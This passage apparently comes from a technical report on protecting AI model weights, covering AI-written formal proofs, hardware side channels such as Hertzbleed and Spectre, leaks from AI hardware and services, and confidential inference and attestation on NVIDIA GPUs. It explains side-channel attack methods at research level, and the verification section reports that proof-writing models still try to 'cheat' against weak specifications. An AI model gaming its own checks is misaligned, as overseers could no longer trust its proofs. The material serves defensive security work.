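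The agents worked on the compiled program for Arm processors rather than its source code. They first had to define in Lean what each Arm instruction does and how memory, registers and Linux processes behave (Tom's Hardware, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*). Other teams could reuse these definitions for other Arm software, perhaps including firmware, but any mistake in them would carry over to every proof that relied on them.

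DeepMind reports over three million lines of proof, while the two figures in Tom's Hardware add up to 6.5 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much, so confidence in the result depends on Lean's checker, the specifications and the model of the processor. DeepMind also tested whether the method could recognise faulty code by putting two previously repaired bugs back into a copy of the program. In both cases the system proved the copy insecure.

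Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, which draws on reporting by *Wired*, notes that the proof does not cover the whole app, that the team benefited from earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation, and that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost. The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the code it covered, which means that DeepMind chose code that was already in good condition, and accelerator firmware may not be.

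*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI-written proofs of Rust cryptographic code cost a few dollars per line of code, with wide variation between algorithms and models. The seL4 team's later estimate for its kernel was roughly $400 per line. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a cryptographic function has a published standard to match, while a kernel's parts all depend on one another. Even so, a difference of that size would make it affordable to verify much larger programs.

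Comparisons of time support the same conclusion. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, described an AI-assisted proof about the part of the Move programming language that checks whether memory references are used safely. The proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, though nobody did the work without AI to test that estimate. Inc. Russia reports that a tool by a researcher named Sun and her colleagues completed a verification project on Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar task had actually taken three specialists five months.

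AI has also begun to produce proved software for the layers near the hardware. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that coding agents wrote a collection of security software in SPARK for machines without an operating system, and proved it as they went. The proof tool confirmed 49,280 conditions, which rule out memory errors, run-time faults and departures from a model of what the code should do. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents moved the CompCert compiler and its proofs from Coq to Lean in six weeks. Porting a proof is easier than writing an original one, because the agents can follow existing definitions and arguments. The port allows other Lean proofs to connect to a verified compiler.

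Quick proofs could help most after the first release. Inc. Russia reports that Apple verified a cryptographic library but has to be conservative about updating it because the audits take so long. Vendors regularly revise accelerator firmware, and they could verify every release if a new proof took days.

There is much less evidence about chips themselves. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Harmonic has extended its proof agent to Verilog, a language engineers use to write RTL, and chipmakers including NVIDIA are testing the agent. In Hasan and colleagues' study of NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design, AI agents listed what needed protection, built a threat model, planned the tests and wrote the code to run them. Their work produced simulations of one module but no proofs about it.

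### Specifications and access to designs

That module also shows why a better prover would not have been enough. A request to it is 50 bits long: 32 for data, 16 for an address, one to mark a write and one to mark whether the sender expects a reply. No bit identifies the sender, so the rule "only authorised senders may change the settings" has no meaning inside the module. Hasan and colleagues suggest adding an identifier, blocking requests until a check approves them, or controlling access before requests arrive. A designer has to choose among these and decide who counts as authorised before there is a security property to prove.

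Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, a *New York Times* report, that someone must write down how an application should behave before an AI can verify it, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong in use. A specification for an accelerator would have to define, among other things, who may read the weights, what the host may learn from the timing of a job, and what must happen to memory when one customer's work ends. These are partly commercial decisions, and no public standard settles them all.

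AI can draft specifications too, but this creates a new risk, because a weak specification is easier to prove than a strong one and a proof checker accepts either. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* found that Lean catches most of the models' errors, though the models still try to "cheat". Chaudhuri, a leader of the Signal work, told *Wired* that he did not want AI to set both the goals and the proofs and so check its own work. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia's report that automated specifications can give developers a false sense of security. The same article cites Will Wilson of Antithesis, a testing company that spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further flaws by testing the verified code.

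Even good specifications may not work together. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* counts dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of the C language and of how memory behaves, and calls the results of past projects "islands of trust". A proof that firmware is safe under one description of memory cannot be directly combined with a proof that a chip implements another. Someone has to prove that the two descriptions agree, or redo one of the proofs. AI may reduce this work, as the CompCert port suggests, but the vendor has to supply the description of an accelerator's hardware.

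The remaining obstacle is access to the designs, and progress in AI does little to remove it. Most of the successful projects worked from public material, such as the code of Signal and WireGuard and the protocols they implement. NVIDIA published the accelerator design that Hasan and colleagues studied, but neither it nor its competitors publish the RTL of their data-centre GPUs. An outside team could not verify those GPUs without the RTL, even with unlimited proving capacity. A vendor could run the proofs in-house and publish only the specification and the result. Customers would then have to trust that the vendor had proved the same design it sent to the factory, or persuade it to let an auditor check.

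## Side channels that cross layers

Parfait's proofs show that a device keeps a secret from an attacker who reads its digital wires. A real attacker might instead share a cache with the victim, hold an antenna near the chip or time the device's replies over a network, so a secret that is safe at one layer can leak through another.

The simplest case is the cache, a small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used data. Reading from it takes a few cycles, while reading from main memory can take hundreds. Suppose an encryption program looks up a table entry whose position depends on the encryption key. The lookup brings that part of the table into the cache and pushes out other data. Another program on the same processor can detect that some of its own data has become slow to read, work out which part of the table was used, and learn something about the key. The operating system's memory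 protection doesn't prevent this even when it works correctly, because neither program reads the other's memory.

Speculative execution makes the problem worse. A fast processor predicts whether a condition will be true, runs ahead on that prediction, and discards the results if it was wrong. Discarding them restores the registers and main memory but not the cache. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that checks whether a position lies inside an array before reading it. The processor may predict that the check will succeed, read beyond the end of the array, and use the value it finds there as the address of a second read. The program as written never does this, but the cache afterwards shows which address the second read touched. This is the Spectre attack, which affects all modern general-purpose processors.

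The usual defence in cryptographic software is constant-time programming, which means that secrets must not affect which instructions run, which addresses they access or how many cycles any instruction takes.

### Hertzbleed

In 2022 Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, in *Hertzbleed*, recovered keys over a network from software that followed the constant-time rules. Their attack relies on simple arithmetic:

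running time = number of cycles / clock frequency

Constant-time programming fixes the number of cycles, but the frequency can vary with the data.

The chain starts with power. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack*, give the standard formula for the power a digital chip uses while it works:

P = α · C · V² · f

Here C is the capacitance of the circuit, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α a measure of how much of the circuit switches between 0 and 1. Different data switch different wires, so α, and therefore the power, depends on the data.

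Power then affects frequency, because modern processors run above their base frequency when they can and slow down when their average power reaches a limit. Hertzbleed ran the same shift instruction repeatedly on all cores of an Intel i7-9700 and changed only the number being shifted. The clock alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz. When more of the number's 64 bits were 1s, the processor used more power and spent more time at the lower frequency.

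The processor adjusts its speed according to total power over millions of cycles, so a key bit that affects one instruction makes no measurable difference. The Hertzbleed attack therefore targeted SIKE, an encryption scheme then being considered for protection against quantum computers, in which one key bit can affect thousands of operations. The attackers crafted messages for which, depending on a single key bit, SIKE's calculation reaches a 0 and produces only 0s from then on. The processor then uses less power, so it runs faster and replies sooner. Qiao's course slides on the attack, *Hertzbleed*, put the difference at about 2 milliseconds in 660. That was enough to recover complete keys from Cloudflare's and Microsoft's versions of SIKE in 36 and 89 hours, respectively.

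The assumption that equal numbers of cycles take equal time was false. Programmers and hardware verifiers can easily miss this assumption because both measure time in cycles. A cycle-by-cycle check like Parfait's would find no leak.

Liu and colleagues at Intel reached a similar result with AES, the most widely used cipher. They recovered every byte of a key from code that uses Intel's AES instructions, even though those instructions take a fixed number of cycles. The leak appears only when the processor reaches a power or current limit, which an attacker can cause by running a power-hungry program alongside the victim. A trusted execution environment does not prevent the attack, because the attacker only has to measure how long the victim takes to run.

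According to *Hertzbleed Attack*, the discoverers' web page, neither Intel nor AMD plans to change its processors' microcode to stop the leak. Cloudflare and Microsoft made their software reject the crafted messages, which slowed the affected operation by 5 and 11 per cent respectively. Turning off the processor's ability to run above its base speed kept the frequency constant in the team's experiments, but it greatly reduces performance and may not work on every configuration.

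Mathematicians later broke SIKE for unrelated reasons, but the team has since applied the channel to two other cryptosystems, ECDSA and Classic McEliece. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes another attack that obtained partial information about intermediate values in a weaker variant of Kyber, but not a whole key.

Other researchers showed in 2023 that GPUs also change speed with their workload. In 2024 Horace He, an engineer who worked on the machine-learning library PyTorch, reported that an NVIDIA A100 multiplied large matrices faster when they contained zeros or other predictable values than when they contained random numbers. He traced the difference to power limits. He was studying performance and did not demonstrate an attack, but his result shows that the first steps of Hertzbleed, in which data affects power draw and power draw affects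 clock speed, also occur on a data-centre accelerator. Accelerators often run close to their power limits during training, so an attacker might not need to add load to reach them.

### What a processor must satisfy

A leakage contract divides responsibility for side channels between the programmer and the chip designer. Guarnieri and colleagues define it as a rule that produces a list of observations for each run of a program, such as the addresses of all its memory accesses. Let Contract(p, s) be that list when program p starts from state s, and let Hardware(p, s) be what an attacker can actually observe, such as the contents of the caches. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program p and all starting states s1 and s2:

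if Contract(p, s1) = Contract(p, s2), then Hardware(p, s1) = Hardware(p, s2)

The programmer must ensure that changing a secret never changes the contract's list. If the processor satisfies the contract, changing the secret then cannot change what the attacker sees, so the program and processor together satisfy noninterference. A longer list makes the contract easier for hardware to satisfy but makes the programmer's task harder.

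The baseline contract lists the program's path and its memory addresses, assuming that instructions run in order without speculation. Constant-time programmers usually rely on this contract. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that a model of a simple in-order processor satisfies it and that a model of a speculative one does not. A weaker contract also lists the addresses that the processor accesses after wrong guesses. Speculative processors can satisfy it, but programmers must then also consider paths that the processor starts by mistake and later discards.

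Guarnieri and colleagues also used contracts to compare proposed hardware defences against Spectre. These defences delay certain speculative reads, or the operations that depend on them, which keeps an untrusted program from using speculation to read outside its permitted memory. None of them makes ordinary constant-time code safe, because a secret that a program has already read legitimately can still leak while the processor follows a wrong guess. A data centre that runs several customers' jobs and handles encryption keys needs protection against both kinds of leak.

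These results cover only the observations included in Hardware(p, s). Guarnieri and colleagues included caches, branch predictors and part of the buffer that tracks unfinished instructions. A processor could satisfy the contract and still be vulnerable to Hertzbleed, because those observations do not include clock frequency.

### Checking real processor designs

Guarnieri and colleagues worked with simplified models of processors. *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) presents LeaVe, a tool that checks contracts against RTL. LeaVe joins two copies of the processor and assumes that their contract observations agree. It starts with a long list of guesses, such as "this register has the same value in both copies", and removes every guess for which a solver finds a counterexample. If the remaining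 guesses include "instructions finish at the same time in both copies", the processor satisfies the contract.

The table shows the strongest contract that LeaVe could prove for six configurations of three open-source RISC-V processors.

| Processor | What timing may reveal, besides the instructions executed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, 2 stages | Nothing | 7 minutes |
| DarkRISCV, 3 stages | Nothing | 11 minutes |
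| Sodor, 2 stages | Outcomes of branches | 1.6 hours |
| Ibex, default | Outcomes of branches; whether a divisor is 0; whether memory accesses are aligned | 24.7 hours |
| Ibex with a small cache | Outcomes of branches; whether a divisor is 0; memory addresses | 23.3 hours |
| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | As for the default, plus the numbers multiplied | 21.5 hours |

Some of these leaks are hard to foresee from the instruction set. Sodor always predicts that a branch's condition will not hold, so the branch takes longer when the condition holds, even if both outcomes lead to the next instruction. On Ibex, division takes 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 and 37 cycles otherwise. The usual constant-time contract does not cover divisors, so a program could follow it and still leak on Ibex if it divided by a secret.

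LeaVe assumes that the processor computes correctly and leaves that proof to other tools. That assumption cut the time needed to check Sodor from 33 hours to less than two. LeaVe also assumes that no interrupts or exceptions occur, although they occur constantly on a real server.

Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, showed what that assumption can hide. They proved both correctness and freedom from timing leaks for a four-stage RISC-V processor with branch prediction and interrupts. The proof failed at first because the usual constant-time contract does not list writes to the configuration register that holds the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives. Anything a program writes to that register can influence the timing, so they had to add these writes to the contract. They then linked the processor proof to a checker for constant-time programs and obtained a single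 theorem about the Salsa20 cipher running on this processor. The proof treats the memory system as an abstract model and excludes power use and physical access.

Unique Program Execution Checking (UPEC) looks for leaks without requiring a contract. In *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking*, Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues (2018) also join two copies of a processor, identical except for a secret in protected memory. They check whether any program without access to the secret can behave differently in the two copies, in its results or its timing. As *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) explains, the solver starts from an arbitrary state that stands for every possible history, so a window of a few cycles can reveal faults that a simulation from start-up might take very long to reach. However, some of these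 states can never occur, and engineers have to rule them out.

The method raises one kind of alarm when the secret reaches an internal buffer, which may be harmless, and another when the secret affects something a program can observe. *VeriCHERI* (2024) extends UPEC to processors with CHERI, a system that attaches access permissions to pointers.

Fadiheh and colleagues tested UPEC on RocketChip, an open-source processor with about 250,000 lines of RTL. The proof took about three hours when the secret was in the cache. The original design was not vulnerable to Orc, the attack they describe. They made it vulnerable by changing 17 lines to bypass a buffer in the cache, which made the processor slightly faster and left its results correct. A forbidden read still failed, but the time the processor took to recover depended on the secret, so an attacker could learn a byte in at most 256 attempts.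 A designer could have made the same change as an ordinary optimisation, and the processor would still have passed functional tests.

Researchers later used UPEC to find weaknesses that nobody had planted. One of these, in the open-source microcontroller Pulpissimo, let one task learn about another's memory accesses. They also applied the method to BOOM, a processor with deep speculative execution. A data-centre GPU is far larger than any of these designs.

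### Time protection in seL4

An operating system can prevent some leaks even on a processor that satisfies no strong contract. In 2019 Ge, Yarom, Chothia and Heiser added mechanisms they called time protection to the seL4 microkernel. Time protection aims to stop programs from affecting each other's speed, much as memory protection stops them from reading each other's data.

The kernel divides large caches by giving each program pages of memory that map to different parts of the cache. It cannot divide the small caches and branch predictors inside a core, so it clears them whenever it switches programs. Clearing a cache takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data, and this delay would itself leak information. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next program. It also keeps a separate copy of most of its code for each program, because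 shared kernel code would leave traces in the cache.

These measures need hardware support. None of the processors the team tested offered a complete way to clear the state inside a core. Researchers have since added an instruction for this to an open-source RISC-V processor, and in 2023 the seL4 group published a formal model intended to connect time protection to the kernel's confidentiality proof. Time protection works best when programs take turns on a core. It cannot stop programs running simultaneously on different cores from slowing each other down as they compete for the connection to memory.

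### Masking and the probing model

Software cannot make a chip use the same power for every value, but masking can make each value the chip handles independent of the secret. To hold a secret bit a, the chip draws a random bit a0 and computes a1 = a ⊕ a0, where ⊕ (exclusive-or) gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Each of these two bits, called shares, is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever a is, so recovering a requires both.

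Ishai, Sahai and Wagner gave the idea a formal basis in 2003 with the probing model, in which an attacker may read a fixed number of wires. A circuit is secure against one probe if the values on any single wire have the same probabilities whatever the secret is. Real attackers measure the power consumption of the whole chip, but they must combine noisy information about every share. With enough noise, the number of measurements they need grows exponentially with the number of shares.

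Calculating with shares takes care. To multiply two masked bits a and b, a circuit can draw another random bit r and compute two output shares:

c0 = a0b0 ⊕ r

c1 = ((r ⊕ a0b1) ⊕ a1b0) ⊕ a1b1

c0 ⊕ c1 equals ab. The brackets mean the circuit adds r first, so every partial sum looks random and an attacker with a single probe learns nothing. An engineer can prove this by checking each wire.

In a real chip, signals reach a gate at slightly different times. Suppose r arrives late and its wire still holds 0. For a fraction of a nanosecond, the wire for c1 carries a0b1 ⊕ a1b0 ⊕ a1b1, which equals ab ⊕ a0b0. a0b0 is 0 three times out of four, and in those cases the wire briefly carries the true product, ab. The proof was valid under its assumption that each wire holds one value per cycle, but these brief extra values, called glitches, violate that assumption. In 2005 Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald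 used glitches to attack masked AES hardware.

Newer versions of the probing model allow for glitches by assuming that a probe on a wire reveals every input that feeds it. Other physical effects can still undo masking. If a chip overwrites a0 with a1 in the same register, the register changes exactly when a is 1, so its power use reveals the secret. Hertzbleed measured this kind of effect on Intel processors, whose power use depends on how many bits change. A weak random number generator or interference between neighbouring wires can also make the shares depend on each other.

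Masking takes too much time and chip area for most of an accelerator's work, because the number of products in a masked multiplication grows with the square of the number of shares. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu built a masked circuit for a small neural network in 2020. It took 2.8 times as long as the unprotected version and needed 2.3 times the area. Designers are more likely to use masking in the small circuits that handle keys.

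### What a leakage test can show

Because a proof may omit a physical effect, laboratories also measure the finished chip. In the most common test, they record its power use or radiation many times with one fixed input and many times with random inputs. *Towards Automated Detection of Single-Trace Side-Channel Vulnerabilities in Constant-Time Cryptographic Code* (2023) describes the comparison as a t-test between two sets of measurements. At each moment in the recording, the laboratory calculates Welch's t:

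t = (m1 − m2) / √(s1²/n1 + s2²/n2)

The two sets have means m1 and m2, standard deviations s1 and s2, and n1 and n2 recordings. By convention, the chip fails if t goes above 4.5 or below −4.5. If there is no leak, chance produces such a value about seven times in a million. A recording can contain a million moments, so laboratories often repeat the test and count a failure only if it recurs at the same moment.

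Whether a chip passes depends on how many recordings the laboratory makes. Suppose a leak shifts the average by 1 per cent of a standard deviation. With 100,000 recordings in each set, t is about 0.01 × √50,000, or 2.2, and the chip passes. With a million in each set, t is about 7.1 and the same chip fails. An attacker with more time, a better antenna or a better place to put it can find a leak that the laboratory missed.

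The basic test also compares only averages. A chip with two-share masking may draw the same average power for every secret and still leak when an attacker combines measurements from two moments. The test might also miss a leak that appears only for inputs the laboratory did not try. A failed test shows that the measurements depend on the data, but not that anyone could recover a key from them.

The test can still expose problems that timing analysis misses. Programmers often replace a secret-dependent branch with a selection word that is all 0s for one choice and all 1s for the other. This keeps the number of cycles constant, but the two words are easier to distinguish by power use because they differ in every bit.

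### Leaks from AI hardware and services

Researchers have measured side channels in several kinds of AI hardware, but few of the attacks recovered weights. One that did was BarraCUDA, by Horváth and colleagues. They placed a probe near an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer with a GPU that is used in products such as robots, and recorded its electromagnetic radiation while it ran image-recognition networks. For each unknown weight, they compared the recordings with predictions for every candidate value and kept the best match. The attack requires physical access and many runs on known inputs, and the networks it targeted were tiny compared with a frontier model.

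TPUXtract, published by Kurian and colleagues in 2024, identified the type and settings of each layer of a neural network with 99.91 per cent accuracy from the electromagnetic radiation of the chip running it. The chip was Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for cameras and similar devices. A thief could use those settings to build a network with the same architecture but would still have to train it.

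Attacks on larger machines need no antenna but have revealed less. In 2023 Dutta and colleagues showed that a program on one GPU of an NVIDIA DGX-1 server could observe another GPU's cache through the link between them, recognise which application was running there, and estimate the size of a neural network layer. NVBleed (2025) used competition for the same kind of link to identify applications, and showed that the leak crossed between virtual machines on Google's cloud.

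GateBleed (2025), like Hertzbleed, exploits a timing difference that power management creates. Recent Intel server processors partly switch off their matrix arithmetic unit when it is idle, so the next calculation on it takes longer. Kalyanapu and colleagues used these delays to tell which "expert", or specialised part of a model, had handled an input, and to guess with 81 per cent accuracy whether a given example had been in a model's training data.

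Other leaks reveal what users discuss. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but an eavesdropper can see the size and timing of each packet. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published Whisper Leak, in which they trained classifiers on these patterns to detect conversations about a chosen topic. When unrelated conversations outnumbered those about money laundering by 10,000 to one, the classifier could still identify some of the money laundering conversations without a false alarm for many of the 28 models tested, though it missed most of the conversations on that topic. Several providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, began adding random padding to their answers, which makes the attack less accurate but does not eliminate it.

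Shared caches cause a similar problem in AI services. Providers save computation by storing intermediate results for recent prompts, so repeated prompts get faster answers. Gu and colleagues reported in 2025 that seven providers shared these stored results between customers, which could let one customer test whether another had recently sent a particular prompt. Response times also suggested which type of architecture one of OpenAI's models used.

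No published side-channel attack appears to have extracted the weights of a frontier model from a data-centre accelerator. These accelerators process many values at once, which makes each one harder to pick out, and an attacker may not know the inputs. Most published attacks also came from small academic teams, and a state could spend far more.

### Keys leak faster than weights

The size of a secret largely determines how dangerous a slow channel is. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes, while a terabyte of weights (8 × 10^12 bits) would take about 250,000 years. The table repeats the calculation for measured channels. The Hertzbleed row uses the faster attack, which recovered a 378-bit key in 36 hours.

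| Channel | Rate | 256-bit key | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertzbleed, against SIKE | 10.5 bits per hour | 1 day | 87 million years |
| Example | 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| NVBleed, covert channel | 70,000 bits per second | 4 milliseconds | 3.6 years |
| Dutta and colleagues, covert channel | 3.95 megabytes per second | 8 microseconds | 3 days |

Slow channels therefore matter mainly because they can leak keys. A thief who has copied the encrypted weights from a storage drive needs only the key to read them, and a stolen signing key could let an attacker pass off altered firmware as genuine. Evaluators can get the most from masking, leakage contracts and laboratory tests by applying them first to the circuits and software that handle keys, because these components are also small enough to verify.

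The two fastest rows in the table are covert channels, which need a different defence. The attacker controls a program at each end, and the sender deliberately creates delays for the receiver to measure. The sender must already have access to the weights, for example because an insider planted it in the software that runs the model. At the highest rate in the table, it could pass a terabyte to a neighbouring customer's GPU in three days without sending anything over the network. An operator can block that route by never letting two customers share a group of linked GPUs.

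## Isolation and remote attestation on AI accelerators

The key that decrypts a model's weights has to reach the accelerator, which is often in a machine that someone else owns. Before sending the key, a developer who rents servers wants evidence that the cloud company's administrators cannot read the decrypted weights. Trusted execution environments and remote attestation are meant to provide that evidence. Engineers call running models this way "confidential inference".

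*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, starts from three parties who do not trust one another. The model's owner wants to hide the weights, the user wants to hide prompts and answers, and the cloud company wants to show the other two that it cannot see any of this data.

### From the fused key to the first answer

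NVIDIA's H100 GPU supports such a session, but NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its protections work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the missing detail in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed between the software and the chip, and compared the results with the company's patents.

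A session depends on a unique, unchangeable key that NVIDIA burns into fuses on each chip during manufacture. A chain of certificates links the key to NVIDIA's root certificate.

When the GPU starts, code fixed in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the next. The chip also computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the firmware it loads. It combines such hashes with its fused secret to produce an attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key.

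The H100 cannot provide a confidential session on its own. The customer's software runs on the CPU in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the hypervisor. AMD's version of this technology is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. NVIDIA's driver runs inside the virtual machine and uses the SPDM protocol to establish a master secret with the GPU. The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic.

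The GPU also blocks most of the host's direct access to its control registers and memory. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million register positions and found 1,042 that still returned a value other than zero or an error code. NVIDIA does not document what every one of these does, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them is dangerous.

Next, a verifier requests evidence, normally sending a fresh random number to be signed with it so that an attacker can't replay an old report. The GPU returns 64 records containing hashes of its firmware and configuration, signed with the attestation key. The CPU signs a separate report on the virtual machine. The verifier follows the certificates to NVIDIA's root, asks an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked, and compares the hashes with approved values, which NVIDIA also supplies.

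If everything matches, the model's owner can release the weight key. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed evidence. The owner's key server checks the evidence and encrypts the weight key with that public key. The host relays the encrypted weight key but cannot read it.

The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights. It encrypts them again for the GPU and places them in a shared buffer. The GPU copies them into a protected region of its own memory and decrypts them. They stay unencrypted there while the model runs, protected by access control and by the difficulty of opening a package that holds both the GPU and its memory. When the memory is freed, the GPU overwrites it.

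Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in this traffic but did not recover any weights. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not the data that tracks their order. A malicious host can therefore see when the GPU receives commands, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them. The engine that wipes the GPU's memory can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so an attacker could alter the signal that wiping is finished. Weights and user data move through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software, so the team could only infer how they are protected. The team reported all its findings to NVIDIA.

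### What a valid report establishes

A valid pair of reports is evidence that, at the time of signing, a GPU whose key NVIDIA certified had loaded approved firmware and a CPU whose key its maker certified had started the expected virtual machine. This holds only if the keys are still secret and the manufacturers are honest. NVIDIA certifies the GPU, decides which firmware is acceptable and answers queries about revoked certificates, so a customer who distrusts NVIDIA gains little from checking the signatures.

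Attestation reports do not establish where the machine is. The same GPU would produce the same hashes in Virginia or in a warehouse abroad. A verifier can put an upper bound on the distance by timing the reply to a challenge. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the sender is at most 300 kilometres away, because light can travel only 600 kilometres there and back in that time. This bounds the distance to whatever holds the key, which may not be the original chip.

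Attestation reports also do not show whether anyone has physically altered the machine. Their hashes cover firmware and settings, which a probe soldered to a memory module does not change.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so later changes may go unnoticed.

A matching hash also does not mean that the approved code is safe. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application flaws among the risks its design does not cover. An approved program will pass attestation even if it has a bug that lets a crafted prompt read its memory. If the owner forgot to remove an old version with a known flaw from the approved list, an attacker can run that version and request the weight key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave".

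Another weakness is that people review the source code, while the chip measures the compiled program. An intruder in the build system could add a leak that appears in no source file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which every party compiles the same source and checks that the results are identical. If an exact match is not feasible, reviewers can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, but this provides weaker evidence.

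### The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

Anyone who can change the key server's rules can obtain the weights. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there could edit the rules and decrypt the weights, and so could the cloud company. A key server on the developer's own premises avoids this, but the developer has to build it securely and verify the attestation evidence correctly.

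The third option is to generate and keep the key inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report as effectively requiring this at SL4 and SL5. RAND also calls for the TEE to resist physical attack and to run only code that has been specified, audited and signed in advance. The commercial CPU and GPU protections described here exclude at least some physical attacks from their threat models, so they need further protection to meet the requirement on physical attack.

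The design allows two ways of bringing an accelerator inside the boundary. If the accelerator has its own TEE, the weights can stay encrypted until they reach it, with the CPU only forwarding them. On the H100, by contrast, the virtual machine on the CPU decrypts the weights first. If the accelerator has no TEE, the CPU's protected environment can take exclusive control of it, but the weights then cross the link to the accelerator unencrypted.

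Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a version of confidential inference, still in development that June, for accelerators that do not fully support it. A small "loader" in a separate virtual machine would be the only software with access to decrypted weights. The rest of the system, which is larger and changes often, would send the loader encrypted requests. The loader would run only programs signed by a server that checks that several engineers have reviewed the code. This would greatly reduce the amount of software that must be trusted.

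However, this version lacks the encrypted memory that the joint study calls for, because the features for sharing such memory with accelerators were not yet well established. Anthropic said it would meanwhile rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor, so those providers still had to be trusted. Anthropic described the work as early research and did not say which products would use it.

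### Support and cost on current accelerators

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. On Hopper, a customer can use several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, but NVIDIA leaves the NVLink connections between them unencrypted for speed. Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs.

Other manufacturers give outsiders less to examine. Google announced in November 2025 that its Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on Google TPUs in hardware-secured enclaves. Researchers have built TEEs for other accelerators, including Graphcore's.

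Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance overhead of confidential computing on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test on the same server with protection on and off. They work at Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but may have a commercial interest in confidential computing. The table compares their results with NVIDIA's.

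| Workload | Measured by | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a 397-billion-parameter model, B300 | NVIDIA (vendor figures) | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput |
| One B200, serving software as shipped | Asad and Grunseid | 34–39% lower throughput |
| One B200, patched software | Asad and Grunseid | About 1% lower, 6.5% at worst |
| Eight B200s, long answers | Asad and Grunseid | About 3% lower throughput |
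| Eight B200s, short answers | Asad and Grunseid | About 14% lower throughput |
| Eight B200s, training | Asad and Grunseid | 11–24% more time per step |

The two sets of results broadly agree, but both depend on software changes that Asad and Grunseid say are not yet standard. Without those changes, protection forces the GPU to wait while each new token is copied back to the CPU. A customer who only switches protection on could lose over a third of the GPU's output.

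On one GPU, most of the added delay comes from sending the GPU instructions. Each submission takes about 12 microseconds longer because the CPU and GPU must encrypt and check it. One popular serving program made about 185 submissions for each generation step, so the expected delay was 2.2 milliseconds per step, and Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28. This estimate was less accurate for their own stripped-down test program, where 181 submissions should have added 2.2 milliseconds but added 3.7. Combining many operations into one submission removes most of the delay, and the calculations themselves run at almost full speed.

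When several GPUs work together, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software cannot remove. It reduced raw bandwidth by 11 to 18 per cent and made small transfers take about four times as long. Models that exchange more data between GPUs therefore slow down more, and training slows most because the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results. Asad and Grunseid summarise the training overhead as 10 to 13 per cent, but a run that used 8-bit arithmetic took 24 per cent longer.

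None of these figures covers a frontier training run, which uses many servers. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server. They note that protection blocks direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory, so data going to another server must pass through the CPUs at both ends. An industry standard called TDISP would let a verified device read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, which might remove this detour. Linux gained initial support for the underlying link encryption in February 2026.

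Turning on protection also disables the GPU's precise timers and profiling tools so that attackers cannot use them as side channels. This leaves engineers with less information for diagnosing slow or faulty jobs.

### Attacks on the memory bus

A confidential virtual machine's data leaves the CPU encrypted and travels over a bus to ordinary memory modules. Intel and AMD designed their memory encryption for speed and large capacities. The same data written to the same address produces the same ciphertext every time, until the key changes. The processor cannot reliably verify that the ciphertext it reads back is the latest version. Intel's early SGX enclaves did check this, but they protected only a small amount of memory, and Intel dropped the check when it extended SGX to servers.

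Three groups of results published in October 2025 show what an attacker can do with a device between the CPU and its memory.

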